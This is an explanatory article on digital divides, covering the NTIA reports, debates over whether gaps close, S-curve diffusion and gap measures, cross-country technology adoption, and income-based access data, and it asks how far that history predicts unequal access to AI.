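# Digital divides and unequal access to AI: how far the history of computing is a guide

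## What a digital divide is and why AI is compared with one

A digital divide is a gap between groups of people or countries in their access to digital technology, their use of it, or the benefit they get from it. The simplest example is a household without a computer in a country where most households have one. Researchers now also apply the term to people who have access but lack skills, such as someone with a fast connection who cannot find a tax form online. Americans began using the phrase in the mid-1990s, when the concern was home computers. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many researchers and institutions have applied the phrase to AI.

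The comparison is attractive because it lets people make predictions. If AI spreads as computers and the internet did, their history shows roughly who will get AI late and which inequalities will remain once they have it. These predictions are only as good as the interpretation of that history, which Americans already disagreed about in 2000.

### From telephones to the "digital divide"

The idea of a digital divide grew out of telephone policy. From the 1930s, the American goal of "universal service" meant affordable telephone service for everyone, and officials measured progress by counting the households with a phone. By 1994 nearly 94 percent had one. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, thought this count was incomplete. Under Larry Irving, the agency paid the Census Bureau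 to add questions about computers and modems (which connected computers to telephone lines) to a survey of 54,000 households in November 1994.

NTIA published the results in July 1995 in *Falling Through the Net*, subtitled as a survey of the "have nots." Irving's staff sorted households by income, race, age, education and region. They found that computer ownership was lowest among the rural poor, at 4.5 percent of rural households with incomes under $10,000. The report does not use the term "digital divide."

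NTIA also found, less expectedly, that among households with the equipment, low-income and minority families were often the keenest users of online classes and job advertisements. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Fewer than a quarter of the few rural poor households with a computer also had a modem, so only about one in a hundred rural poor households had both, and a family that bought a modem on that income was probably unusual in other ways too.

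The phrase "digital divide" entered NTIA's *Falling Through the Net* series with the second report, *Falling Through the Net II: New Data on the Digital Divide* (1998). Computer ownership had risen in every group over three years, but the gap between richer and poorer households had grown, from 38 to 48 percentage points on one of NTIA's comparisons. By the third report, *Falling Through the Net* (1999), many gaps had widened further. The gap between Black and White households with incomes of $75,000 or more had narrowed considerably, however, and NTIA thought that further price cuts might help close the divide more generally.

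Nobody knows who coined the term. Irving wrote to an online discussion list, "I am certain I stole the term," but could not say from whom. The communication scholar David Gunkel collected his account and several rival ones in *Second thoughts* (2003). According to Gunkel, Amy Harmon of the *Los Angeles Times* used the phrase in 1996 for the split between people who welcomed new technology and people who distrusted it, but Gary Andrew Poole had already used it in the *New York Times* for unequal computing in schools. (Gunkel dates its first appearance in the NTIA reports to 1999, a year too late.) Others credit Lloyd Morrisett, a former president of the Markle Foundation, but he found no trace of it in his papers and doubted the story, according to a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, *digital divide* (2013). A contributor to the thread found the phrase in a newspaper book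 review of November 6, 1995.

President Bill Clinton brought the digital divide to a national audience in his State of the Union address of January 2000, when he called for closing the divide between "those who've got the tools and those who don't." He proposed training for new teachers, technology centers in 1,000 communities and tax incentives for companies that helped. His staff published the passage as part of a wider program, *From Digital Divide to Digital Opportunity*. In an agenda issued on February 2, the White House conceded that competition and technical progress were already doing much to close the divide, since the computing power available at a given price was doubling every 12 to 18 months. Clinton's critics based their case on the same fact.

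### Powell's Mercedes and Compaine's television sets

A year later George W. Bush was president and Michael Powell had just become chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephones and broadcasting. When reporters asked Powell about the digital divide, he replied, "I think there is a Mercedes divide," and explained that he would like a Mercedes but could not afford one. The EDU Ledger's *'Mercedes Divide' Comment from New FCC Chair Causes More than a Ripple* collected the angry responses. Next TV's *Democracy digitized* gives a longer version of the remark, in which Powell said he did not mean to be "completely flip."

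Besides making the joke, Powell told reporters that he did not regard the digital divide as the same thing as universal service, and that trying to bridge it could threaten innovation (Gregson, 2001, *Powell not a crusader against Digital Divide*). On this view, the government makes sure everyone can have a telephone but leaves people to buy computers when they can afford them. Keith Abouchar of the Benton Foundation, which ran a clearinghouse on the divide, answered that the issue was having an ordinary Toyota Celica "and being able to drive it." He meant that a computer had become a necessity and that owning one was not enough. Three years later, consumer advocates complained in the Consumer Federation of America's *Expanding the Digital Divide and Falling Behind on Broadband* (2004) that NTIA under Bush had in effect declared the problem solved.

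Benjamin Compaine, a research affiliate at MIT, had already made the fuller case for leaving the divide alone. He argued that new technologies start out expensive and then get cheap. The first television sets cost an average worker 3.6 weeks' pay, and by the late 1990s a much better set cost less than four days' pay. Compaine (2000), in *Re-Examining the Digital Divide*, put a basic computer at about $600, or 1.4 weeks' pay, and pointed to companies that offered free internet access in return for showing advertisements. The groups that had started behind were adopting faster than the population as a whole. Many people still offline did not want to be online. In one survey of people who felt "left behind" in computers, barely a fifth blamed the cost, and a third were not interested. He also held that people of all incomes used the internet in much the same way once they had it.

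This has aged rather well on access inside the United States. By 2019, when Lutz reviewed two decades of research in *Digital Inequalities in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, about nine in ten Americans were online and the gaps by race and sex had largely closed, though rural people, people over 65 and people who had not finished high school still lagged. But the record cannot show whether the divide closed by itself, because the E-rate, a federal program that discounts internet connections for schools and libraries, was spending $2.25 billion a year by 2001. Compaine had already argued that poorer schools made most of their gains before much of that money arrived. *A Review of The Digital Divide*, which assesses the book he went on to edit, still found that the book gave the case for public policy "short shrift".

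Compaine qualified his argument in two ways that matter for AI. He wrote only about the United States, and Lutz found the divide between countries still very large. Chatbot subscriptions are billed monthly, and Compaine noticed that services billed this way, such as telephone lines and cable, spread more slowly than products people buy once, such as televisions.

### From having a computer to gaining by it

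Researchers now distinguish three levels of digital divide. The first-level divide is the gap in access, which NTIA set out to measure. The second-level divide is the gap in skills and kinds of use among people who already have access. The third-level divide is the gap in the benefits and harms people experience from using the technology.

The sociologist Eszter Hargittai, then at Princeton, named the second-level digital divide, meaning differences in how well people can use the web. The number of Americans online had risen from 25 million in 1995 to 83 million in 1999, and she reasoned that as more people went online, counting them would reveal less about inequality. Her team recruited volunteers from randomly drawn addresses, sat them at a familiar type of computer, and recorded the screen while they looked for assigned information online. *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2001) gives preliminary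 results for about sixty English-speaking adults from suburban New Jersey, all of whom already used the web at least monthly. They differed widely in how long they took to find various kinds of information, which shows that access does not make people equally able. The sample was too small and narrow to show how far income or schooling explains the differences.

This does not directly refute Compaine, who thought that people online behaved alike. His evidence was about which activities people chose, such as chat, sports and games, while hers was about how well they did what they set out to do. For example, two people might both look for health advice, but only one might find it.

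The yes-or-no view of the divide had other problems too. Gunkel uses an example from the scholar Mark Warschauer: a professor in Los Angeles has a very fast connection in her office, a student in Seoul goes to a cybercafé, and an activist in rural Indonesia has no computer or telephone line, but colleagues download what she needs. Sorting these three into "haves" and "have nots" loses most of what matters. The Dutch scholar Jan van Dijk went further, arguing that the problem of digital inequality really begins once people have a device and start using it in their daily lives. He writes in *Digital Divide* that research from 2005 to 2015 focused mainly on skills and use.

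Researchers arrived at the third level by asking what people gained from their skills. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015) concluded in *The Third-Level Digital Divide* that people of higher social status achieved more by using the internet, and that the difference lay in these results rather than in how much they used it. Researchers mostly measure such gains by asking people whether, for example, the internet saved them money or helped them improve their health, so the findings depend on people judging cause and effect correctly. Lutz reports that in later surveys, people's skills, habits and attitudes predicted their gains better than their income or education did. Status may affect gains largely through skill, in which case teaching people digital skills could narrow the third-level gap.

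### Carrying the comparison over to AI

Lutz was already applying the three levels to AI in 2019, when the AI product in many homes was a smart speaker such as Amazon's. He worried that these devices struggled with accents and dialects and gave their owners far less freedom than a laptop does. In *The intensified digital divide*, a short essay without new data, Hendawy (2024) argues that the new divide in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, is between people who can understand, create or control such systems and people who cannot. *Learning to Adopt Generative AI* (2024) splits the problem into an access divide and a capability divide, which closely match the first two levels.

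The institutions that compare unequal access to AI with the digital divide are mostly concerned with gaps between countries. World Bank authors call the gap in AI the "frontier extension" of the digital divide. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which publishes figures on AI use around the world, compares the Global North with the Global South, roughly the richer and the poorer countries. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has also made the comparison with the digital divide.

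Comparisons between countries usually rely on the World Bank's income groups, which sort countries by national income per person into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. They also have to account for language, because a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. English is a high-resource language because so much digital text exists in it. A low-resource language has little digital text or speech to train AI on, though it may have many speakers. Hausa, a low-resource language in West Africa, has tens of millions.

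Several things can keep a person from using a chatbot or limit their use of it. The system usually runs on the company's computers, so the user needs an internet connection and a device, generally a phone or a laptop. People whom the older digital divide left without a device or a connection therefore lack access to chatbots too. The user may also need an account, which some companies do not offer in every country, though some services waive this requirement for basic use. Free plans typically limit how much someone can ask or which models they can use, and paid plans loosen those limits for a monthly fee.

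The most hopeful reply to the comparison is leapfrogging, which means skipping an older technology and adopting its successor directly. Many people in Africa and Asia got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. Similarly, the hope is that someone who never learned to use a computer could ask a chatbot a question in ordinary speech, and that a country that came late to computing need not come late to AI. But a chatbot needs a device and a connection, whereas mobile phones did not need landlines. People who leapfrogged to the mobile internet also often got a lesser version of it. Lutz describes research that calls this second-class access, because small screens and keyboards make it hard to do things like edit a document. Still, if asking a question in plain words takes less skill than searching the web, leapfrogging could reduce the second-level divide, in skills, even where it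 does nothing for the first-level divide, in access.

The parallel between AI and the older divides can be broken into four testable claims. A person can accept some and reject others, as Compaine did when he assumed the first and denied the third.

1. **The rich get the technology first and others follow.** Clinton's officials and their critics agreed on this much about computers. They disagreed about how long the others would wait, and whether they would catch up without help.
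2. **Speakers of poorly supported languages are served late.** The American debate of the 1990s had little to say about this, because NTIA was counting machines in one mostly English-speaking country.
3. **Gaps in use remain after access.** If this holds for AI, a count of people with chatbot accounts will understate the inequality, as a count of people online did by 2001.
4. **Those already ahead gain most.** This is the third-level divide, and the hardest of the four to test, since it requires knowing what people would have achieved without the technology.

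## How a technology spreads and how a gap is measured

To test whether latecomers to a technology ever catch up, researchers need a model of diffusion (the spread of a technology through a population over time) and a way to measure the gap between two groups. The same data can show that gap growing, shrinking or staying the same, depending on how researchers calculate it.

### The S-curve

Most accounts of diffusion go back to Everett Rogers, who set out his theory in 1962 and sorted people by how early they take up something new. *Application of an integral methodological approach to measuring the dynamics* (Dolničar, 2008) summarises his categories as innovators (the first 2.5 percent), early adopters (the next 13.5 percent), an early majority (34 percent), a late majority (34 percent) and laggards (the last 16 percent). These percentages are a convention, based on Rogers's assumption that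 adoption dates follow a bell curve, which he cut at one and two standard deviations from the average date.

The total number of people who have adopted a technology, plotted year by year, forms an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first because few people have the technology and few others have seen it in use, then steepens as users spread it to others. Some technologies also become more useful as more people have them, a property called network externalities, which DiMaggio and Cohen discuss in *Information Inequality and Network Externalities*. For example, the only person who owns a telephone has nobody to call. Chatbots mostly lack this property, since the first user in a town gets as good an answer as the thousandth, so one reason for a slow start applies less to AI. The curve eventually flattens because hardly anyone is left to adopt the technology.

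The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the share of a group that uses the technology in year t, and m is the midpoint, the year when half the group uses it. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, and e is a constant, about 2.718. With r = 0.5, the number of users grows by about 65 percent a year while almost nobody has the technology. Adoption rises fastest at the midpoint, by 12.5 percentage points a year. It takes just under nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent.

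In the formula, the speed of adoption at any moment is r × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of people who already have the technology and 1 − p is the share who do not. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow again near the end because there are few non-users left to teach. The formula also assumes that everybody eventually adopts, which becomes important later.

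### Two groups, five years apart

Suppose two groups follow exactly this curve, with r = 0.5, and differ only in that the second reaches every level five years after the first.

| Years from first group's midpoint | First group (%) | Second group (%) | Gap in points | Ratio | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.4 | 10 | 0.9 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 5 |
| 0 | 50 | 7.6 | 42.4 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 78 | 22.5 | 55.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
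| 4.4 | 90 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 9.2 | 99 | 89.0 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 5 |

The gap between the two groups in percentage points widens sixfold in about seven years and then closes. The ratio of their percentages falls the whole time, from 11 to 1.1, while the number of years between the two groups stays the same.

The ratio between two groups also depends on whether one counts users or non-users. The ratios in the table compare people who have the technology, and by that measure inequality nearly vanishes. But inequality grows tenfold if one counts the people who lack it, because the second group starts with 1.1 times as many non-users as the first and ends with 11 times as many.

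"Widening" and "narrowing" therefore mean little unless we know how the gap is measured and what stage adoption has reached. For example, NTIA reported in 1998 that the gap in home computer ownership was growing. Midway through adoption, the gap would grow like this if poorer households were adopting computers a few years behind richer ones, but also if they were permanently excluded.

In *Physical Access*, van Dijk defends measuring the divide in percentage points. He imagines a developing country that goes from 0.1 to 2 percent online while a developed one goes from 20 to 40 percent. The poor country's share has grown twentyfold and the rich country's has only doubled, but he thinks it misleading to say that the divide is shrinking, because the rich country has added far more users relative to its size. To avoid such conflicts between measures, he recommends odds ratios. A group's odds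 are its number of users divided by its number of non-users, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. He cites a 2003 recalculation by Martin, who used odds ratios to dispute NTIA's 2002 claim that the American divide was closing. Martin found that the poorest households had taken up the internet more slowly than the richest between 1998 and 2001.

An advantage of odds ratios is that two groups on the same logistic curve keep the same ratio at every stage of adoption (12.2 in the worked example). But odds ratios do not support van Dijk's own illustration. In his imaginary pair of countries, the odds ratio falls from about 250 to about 33, so by the measure he recommends, the poor country is catching up fast.

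### When the yardsticks disagree in real data

The lag in years is the least familiar of these measures, and the Slovenian economist Pavle Sicherl has done the most to promote it. Sicherl (2003), in *Different Statistical Measures Provide Different Perspectives on Digital Divide*, defines it as the time between the dates at which two groups reach the same level. He applied it to internet users in North America and Western Europe. Between 1998 and 2005, North America's lead stayed at roughly 200 users per thousand people but shrank from 194 percent to 36 percent in relative terms, while Western Europe's lag grew from 3.0 to 4.2 years.

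Europe's lag grew even though its user numbers were rising faster in percentage terms throughout. Its percentage growth was higher because it started from a lower base, but it took longer to add the same number of users. Between 200 and 500 users per thousand, each extra 100 took Europe about 1.6 years and North America between 1.1 and 1.5. The later figures were a market research company's projections, so this example shows how the measures behave but is weak evidence about what happened to Europe.

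*Measuring the Dynamics of Information Societies* (Dolničar, Prevodnik and Vehovar, 2014) compares household internet access in Slovenia and Denmark from 1996 to 2009, using lightly smoothed observed data. At first every measure showed Slovenia falling further behind, but later the measures disagreed. From 2004 to 2009 the gap fell from 26.5 to 20 percentage points and Slovenia rose from 63 to 76 percent of the Danish level, but its lag behind Denmark grew from 3.9 to 6.5 years. As Dolničar and colleagues point out, a Slovenian minister could correctly cite the ratio while critics correctly cited the lag.

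The lag is the most informative of the three measures here. In the late 1990s Slovenia was about a year behind Denmark. If it had followed the same curve from a later start, the lag would have stayed at about a year, but it grew because adoption rose more slowly in Slovenia. The lag also has weaknesses. It shows when Denmark was at Slovenia's current level, but it doesn't show when Slovenia will reach Denmark's current level. And once adoption in the leading country has nearly levelled off, a difference of two or three percentage points can correspond to a lag of many years.

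### Do the groups end at the same level?

The longer-running dispute is about where each group's adoption levels off, and the political scientist Pippa Norris named the two positions. Under normalisation, all groups eventually reach the same level and the gap closes, while under stratification they stop rising at different levels and part of the gap is permanent. In *Understanding the Digital Divide*, a chapter of a book first published in 2001, Norris (2012) traces the disagreement to optimists, who hope the internet will reduce inequality without removing it entirely, and pessimists, who expect it to reinforce existing inequalities.

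Compaine's argument that the divide would close by itself is a normalisation forecast. Van Dijk is the best-known proponent of the opposing view. His general reason is what the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have are given more. He argues in *The “Matthew Effect” and the Rise of Usage Gaps* that people who already have plenty of resources benefit first and most from digital media.

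Van Dijk and Hacker (2003) make more specific objections in *The Digital Divide as a Complex and Dynamic Phenomenon*. They argue that the S-curve only fits a technology that stays the same as it spreads, and computers do not. A computer with an internet connection in 2000 was a different thing from one in 1990. By the time poorer households had dial-up, richer ones were moving to broadband, and the same divides reappeared in broadband access in a milder form. Computers also go out of date faster than televisions, and poor households must pay for them on top of the older media, which they still need. Adoption along an S-curve can also be slow; the telephone took 70 years to become nearly universal in rich countries.

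Van Dijk and Hacker did, however, expect gaps in owning computers and connections to close more or less by saturation, since richer groups run out of people to add. They expected gaps in skill and use to keep widening, but admitted that they had no data over time to prove it. One can thus hold the normalisation view about devices and the stratification view about what people do with them.

Early data mostly cannot show whether a group is adopting a technology late or will level off at a lower ceiling. The curve for a group that levels off at a ceiling K is the logistic formula multiplied by K. If the second group in the worked example never gets beyond 60 percent, its early curve is almost identical to that of a group heading for 100 percent but running one further year behind. When the first group reaches 50 percent, the capped group is at 4.6 percent and the later group at 4.7, a difference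 no survey could detect. When the first group reaches 90 percent, they are at 25 and 31 percent. The difference becomes unmistakable only as the first group approaches 99 percent, when they are at 53 and 83 percent.

The decisive data on a gap are observations of the lagging group made after adoption among the leaders has begun to level off. Until then, any forecast of the gap depends on assumptions. This is a reason for caution with the quarterly series on AI use, which go back a few years at most.

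The point at which a technology spreads fastest can be a poor guide to its final level of adoption. On a logistic curve, growth is fastest at half the final level, so doubling the level at that point should give the ceiling. Growth in Danish household access peaked in 1998, when 24 percent of households had access, which would put the ceiling at 48 percent. Denmark had passed that by 2001 and stood at 83 percent in 2009. Real curves are often lopsided, and Dolničar adds, following Norris, that in developing countries some mass media have spread by slow and steady growth with no steep middle.

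Better evidence comes from asking who is still offline and why. In surveys from 1999 that van Dijk and Hacker cite, about half of the Europeans without an internet connection did not want one. In a group with many such people, internet use will level off at a low rate whatever the price, unless they change their minds or younger people replace them. Dolničar and colleagues built their main forecast for Slovenia on replacement. They assumed that a fifth of Slovenians over 65 were online, compared with two-fifths of Danes that age, that these shares would not change, and that each year young people who were all online would replace one percent of the population. Which pattern a forecast shows can depend on the year chosen. Under these assumptions, the gap looks like stratification in 2020, when 75 percent of Slovenians and 95 percent of Danes are online, and like normalisation by about 2040,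 when the difference is negligible.

They also suggested watching the lag. If the groups are going to converge, it must at some point begin to fall, while under stratification it keeps growing after the gap in percentage points has stabilized.

### Late arrival and thin use

An S-curve tracks how many people or firms have a technology, not how much of it they use. A country where every firm owns one computer and a country where every worker has one could both score 100 percent. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri note in *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) that measures which include the amount per adopter do not follow a logistic curve. They have made the most thorough attempt to separate the date a technology arrives in a country from its intensity of use, meaning how much of it the country uses once it is there.

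Comin and Mestieri's main study, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), covers 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The oldest is the mechanical spindle for spinning yarn, from 1779, and the newest is the internet, which they date to 1983. The others include steamships, railways, electricity, cars, fertiliser, kidney transplants, personal computers and mobile phones. They measure each technology by either the amount of equipment in a country, such as the number of computers, or the output it produced, such as tons of steel from electric furnaces.

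They plot this quantity, relative to national income and on a logarithmic scale, against time. The curves for different countries turn out to have much the same shape, moved sideways or up and down. A sideways shift means that the technology came earlier or later. A vertical shift means that the country uses more or less of it for its income. Leaving out the terms that allow for conditions in the country as a whole, their curve is

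y(t) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of the quantity relative to income, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, which they count from the invention. The expression t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The numbers b and c give the curve its shape and are the same for every country, while a sets its height and differs from one country to the next.

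The logarithm makes the curve steep just after arrival and flatter later, which makes it possible to estimate an arrival date that nobody recorded. If two countries are otherwise alike and one's curve is bending more sharply, the technology must have reached that country more recently. Comin and Mestieri first fitted the common shape to the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and then shifted it to match each other country. From the height a they removed the part due to late arrival. The remainder was the intensity of use, which they expressed relative to the average of 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan.

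The lag averaged 42 years across all technologies and countries, but it fell from 130 years for spindles to 14 for personal computers and mobile phones and 6 for the internet. It fell faster outside the West. According to the trend lines, the rest of the world was about 42 years behind the West for technologies invented around 1820 and a little over three years behind for one invented in 1983.

While adoption lags shrank, the gap in intensity of use grew. On the study's trend line, non-Western countries used technologies invented in 1820 at 55 percent of the Western intensity, and that figure falls by half a percent for each later year of invention, to about 24 percent for 1983. (The percentages are an index scaled by the effect on productivity, so they can't be read as, for example, phones per hundred people.) A 2013 draft of the study, Comin and Mestieri Ferrer's *If Technology Has Arrived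 Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, illustrates both trends with two pairs of countries. Steam and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years after Britain, while personal computers reached Vietnam 11 years after the United States. But the vertical distance between the curves was 0.9 for the ships and 1.6 for the computers on the logarithmic scale.

Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, so the gap grew by a factor of 3.9. To estimate technology's role, Comin and Mestieri put the trends in adoption lags and intensity of use into a model in which a country's productivity depends on which technologies it has and how intensively it uses them. They did not use the actual path of incomes as an input. The model's income gap grew by a factor of 2.95, about three-quarters of the real increase. Late arrival of technologies accounted for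 half of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, lags were converging, and differences in intensity of use caused the divergence. When they held intensity at its pre-industrial level, the model's relative incomes in 2000 were almost the same as in 1820.

If AI follows this pattern, it will reach poor countries quickly, but that speed will be a poor measure of how much they gain from it.

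Those round numbers make the pattern look more certain than it is. The method gave a plausible and precise estimate for only 65 percent of country-technology pairs, mostly because the other series lacked the curved stretch from which it infers the arrival date. About three-quarters of the Western pairs had such an estimate, compared with roughly three-fifths of the rest. The assumption that every country's curve has the same shape is also open to question. Comin and Mestieri could not reject it in 94 percent of cases, but a test on short, noisy series can easily miss a real difference.

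The model also assumes that demand for technology rises in proportion to income. In the paper's estimates from American, British and French data, demand rises 1.6 to 2 times as fast as income. Correcting for this lowers the share of the divergence explained by technology from 75 percent (80 percent in the 2013 draft) to 67 percent, which weakens the conclusion but does not overturn it.

The doubts about the intensity trend matter most for AI. The year of invention explains only 11 percent of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries. Comin and Mestieri acknowledge that the data could also show a single drop around 1860, although a steady decline fits somewhat better. Their 2010 study, which covered 15 technologies, had found only that intensity was failing to converge. Averaged over all the countries they could estimate, intensity was 55 percent of the Western level for personal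 computers, 48 percent for mobile phones and 47 percent for the internet, close to the 47 percent average for all 25 technologies. Cars and tractors were much lower, at 27 and 30 percent. If phones and computers had already departed from the trend, extending it to AI would be a mistake.

They also do not know why intensity diverged. They checked whether newer technologies need more capital, or whether their products are harder to trade, and found little support for either explanation. Geography has not changed in 200 years, and the quality of institutions has become more alike across countries, so neither easily explains the divergence. Without knowing the cause, we cannot say whether use of a technology that runs on phones people already own would diverge in the same way.

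## Income and access to computers, phones and the internet

Rich households and rich countries got computers and internet connections before poor ones. For a long time, many people in poor countries were offline because no network reached them. Now most people who are offline live within range of a network, and the most common obstacle is the price of a phone.

### American households

NTIA found a computer in 24.1 percent of American households in 1994 and in 36.6 percent in 1997. By August 2000, 51 percent had one, and home internet access had risen from 26.2 to 41.5 percent in twenty months, according to *Most U.S. Households Have PCs* (ACHR News, 2000), a trade paper's summary of NTIA's fourth report. The Census Bureau broke down the 2000 figures by family income. Emily Vogels's *Digital divide persists even as Americans with lower incomes make gains in tech adoption* (Pew Research Center,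 2021) reports adults' answers to similar questions.

| Group | Computer (%) | Internet at home (%) | Smartphone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families under $25,000, 2000 | 28 | 19 | – |
| Families with $75,000 or more, 2000 | 88 | 79 | – |
| Adults under $30,000, 2021 | 59 | 57 | 76 |
| Adults with $100,000 or more, 2021 | 92 | 93 | 97 |

The gap in computer ownership between the richer and poorer groups fell from 60 percentage points in 2000 to 33 in 2021. The picture is worse when measured by adoption lag, because the poorer group in 2021 had still not reached the richer group's 2000 level, a lag of more than two decades. The two surveys don't match exactly, because the Census Bureau counted families and Pew counted adults, and Pew's internet column covers only broadband. Pew's bottom group is also poorer than the Census Bureau's, because $25,000 in 2000 bought about as much as $39,000 in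 2021.

When Pew repeated its survey in 2023, 57 percent of adults with household incomes under $30,000 had home broadband, the same as two years earlier, compared with 95 percent of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Late adoption alone therefore does not explain the gap. Part of the reason is that some people use phones instead of home connections. In 2021, 27 percent of adults in the lower-income group had a smartphone but no home broadband. Compaine's forecast that cheap devices would close the gap therefore holds much better for basic internet access than for home computers and broadband.

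The telephone is a useful precedent because it had been spreading for over a century by the 1990s. Universal service had been American policy for six decades, yet according to NTIA's 1998 report, only 76.3 percent of households with incomes under $5,000 had a telephone, compared with about 95 percent of those with incomes of $20,000 to $25,000.

### Rich and poor countries

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates the share of people in each country who have used the internet on any device in the past three months. ITU (2026) puts the figure at 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. The 1998 and 2020 figures below come from two copies of the ITU series, IndexMundi's *High income* and *Low income*, and the 2025 figures come from ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025).

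| Year | High-income (%) | Low-income (%) | Gap in points | Ratio | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 15.8 | 0.02 | 15.7 | about 800 | more than 8 |
| 2020 | 89.8 | 20.6 | 69.2 | 4.4 | about 21 |
| 2025 | 94 | 23 | 71 | 4.1 | about 26 |
| 2026 | 93 | 32 | 61 | 2.9 | 25 to 26 |

The ratio has fallen sharply, the gap in percentage points has more than quadrupled and may have begun to narrow, and the lag has grown. The most recent lag is an estimate. It assumes that internet use in high-income countries kept growing after 1999 at about the pace of the year before, and so passed 32 percent in 2000 or 2001. Low-income countries took from 2020 to 2026 to make the same gain that high-income countries had made in about two years. They are thus on a slower adoption curve as well as a later one, as Slovenia was compared with Denmark.

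The jump from 23 to 32 percent in low-income countries between the last two rows mostly reflects revised estimates rather than growth. The share had taken five years to rise from about 21 to 23 percent, and nobody has reported enough new users to account for a nine-point rise in a single year. ITU revises its earlier estimates every year as new data come in, and the apparent fall in high-income countries, from 94 to 93 percent, is another sign that the editions are not comparable. The low-income figure is the least certain because few poor countries run regular household surveys, so ITU fills the gaps with models based on data such as subscriptions, prices and national income.

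The World Bank also applies its current income groups to past years, so the low-income series covers only countries that are still low-income. It excludes India, which was a low-income country in 2000. The lag in the table therefore overstates how long the countries that were poor in 2000 have waited.

Countries that grew richer did much better. In upper-middle-income countries, 0.62 percent of people were online in 1998, according to IndexMundi's *Upper middle income*. High-income countries had reached that level about six years earlier. By 2020, the share in upper-middle-income countries was 73.4 percent. They trailed high-income countries by about 15 percentage points in 1998 and 16 in 2020, but the gap was far wider in between, as would happen if the two groups followed S-curves a few years apart.

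National averages also don't show how little access the poorest people have. ITU estimated in 2025 that only 14 percent of rural people in low-income countries were online, little more than a third of the urban share.

### What it costs to get online

A person who wants to use the internet has to pay for a device, a connection and electricity, and each of these costs takes a larger share of a small income.

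ITU measures the affordability of internet access as the price of a monthly mobile plan with at least 5 gigabytes of data, relative to gross national income per person. The median price across the world's economies fell to 1.2 percent of income in 2026, below the 2 percent target for affordable broadband set by a UN-backed commission. But in the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies, the median was 6.1 percent. Most people there cannot afford a fixed line. In 2025, ITU reported that a fixed line in low-income countries, where available, cost more than a quarter of average income.

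These percentages understate the burden on the poor because they use average income, and most people in an unequal country earn less than the average. GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, reports that at the end of 2025 the cheapest kind of phone that can go online cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 percent of a month's income, and 76 percent in sub-Saharan Africa.

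In poor countries, a phone is harder to pay for than data because people have to buy it all at once. They can buy a day's worth of data with the money they have, but few lenders will give them credit for a phone. Compaine saw the opposite in the United States, where monthly bills slowed adoption more than the purchase price did.

Compaine's argument also relied on prices continuing to fall, but the cheapest phones are now getting more expensive. Memory chips more than doubled in price between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then rose by another 80 to 90 percent in the second quarter. GSMA attributes the increase to demand from AI data centers. It had estimated that almost 1.6 billion more people could afford a smartphone at $30, and around 2.2 billion more at $20, but it no longer thinks either price is achievable. Building AI is therefore making it harder for some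 people to buy the phones they would use it on.

Surveys of rich countries leave out the cost of electricity. The World Bank and its partner agencies counted 666 million people without electricity in 2023, about 85 percent of them in sub-Saharan Africa. People without power at home can still own a phone, but they have to charge it at a shop or a neighbor's house, often for a fee. Poor supply also raises operators' costs, because a tower without a reliable grid connection needs diesel or batteries. Shanahan and Bahia (2025), in *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025*, therefore treat access to reliable energy as part of the problem of network coverage.

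### Skipping the landline

Despite these costs, the mobile phone reached poor countries far faster than the landline did. Landline subscriptions peaked in 2006 at 19 per 100 people worldwide and have fallen since. In 2025 there were 112 mobile subscriptions per 100 people worldwide. The ITU estimates that low-income countries had 70 and high-income countries 142, only about twice as many.

The first reason is engineering. A landline company has to run a wire to each customer, which costs most where people live far apart and is hardest to recoup where they spend little. A mobile tower serves everyone within range, so adding one more customer costs little. Many state telephone monopolies had also left people on waiting lists for years, and where governments licensed private mobile operators, people could get a phone without waiting for a landline.

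The second reason was prepayment, which operators introduced in the mid-1990s. A company that sends a monthly bill needs to know that the customer has an address and will pay, which excludes many people with irregular earnings. Prepaid customers pay first, so the company takes no credit risk and they can spend a few cents at a time. In many countries receiving a call is free. *The Rules of Beeping* (Donner, 2007) describes how people in Africa also used missed calls as free messages. The caller hung up before the other person answered, and the two had agreed beforehand what that meant.

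Leapfrogging had limits, though. ITU estimates that 57 percent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries owned a mobile phone in 2026, against more than 95 percent in high-income countries. Owning a phone also does not always mean having internet access, since the cheapest models only make calls and send texts. In Africa, 66 percent of people owned a mobile phone in 2025, but only 36 percent were online.

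Poor countries still need fixed broadband but have mostly gone without it. In 2025, ITU counted 39 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people in high-income countries and 0.6 in low-income ones, a ratio of 65 to one. Fixed lines carry almost five times as much data as mobile networks, so people who went straight to mobile have the connection that is worse for heavy use.

### Covered but offline

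GSMA divides people who do not use mobile internet into two groups. The coverage gap is the share of the world's population that lives outside the range of any mobile broadband network. The usage gap is the share that lives within range but does not use mobile internet. In 2024 the coverage gap was 4 percent and the usage gap 38 percent, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025).

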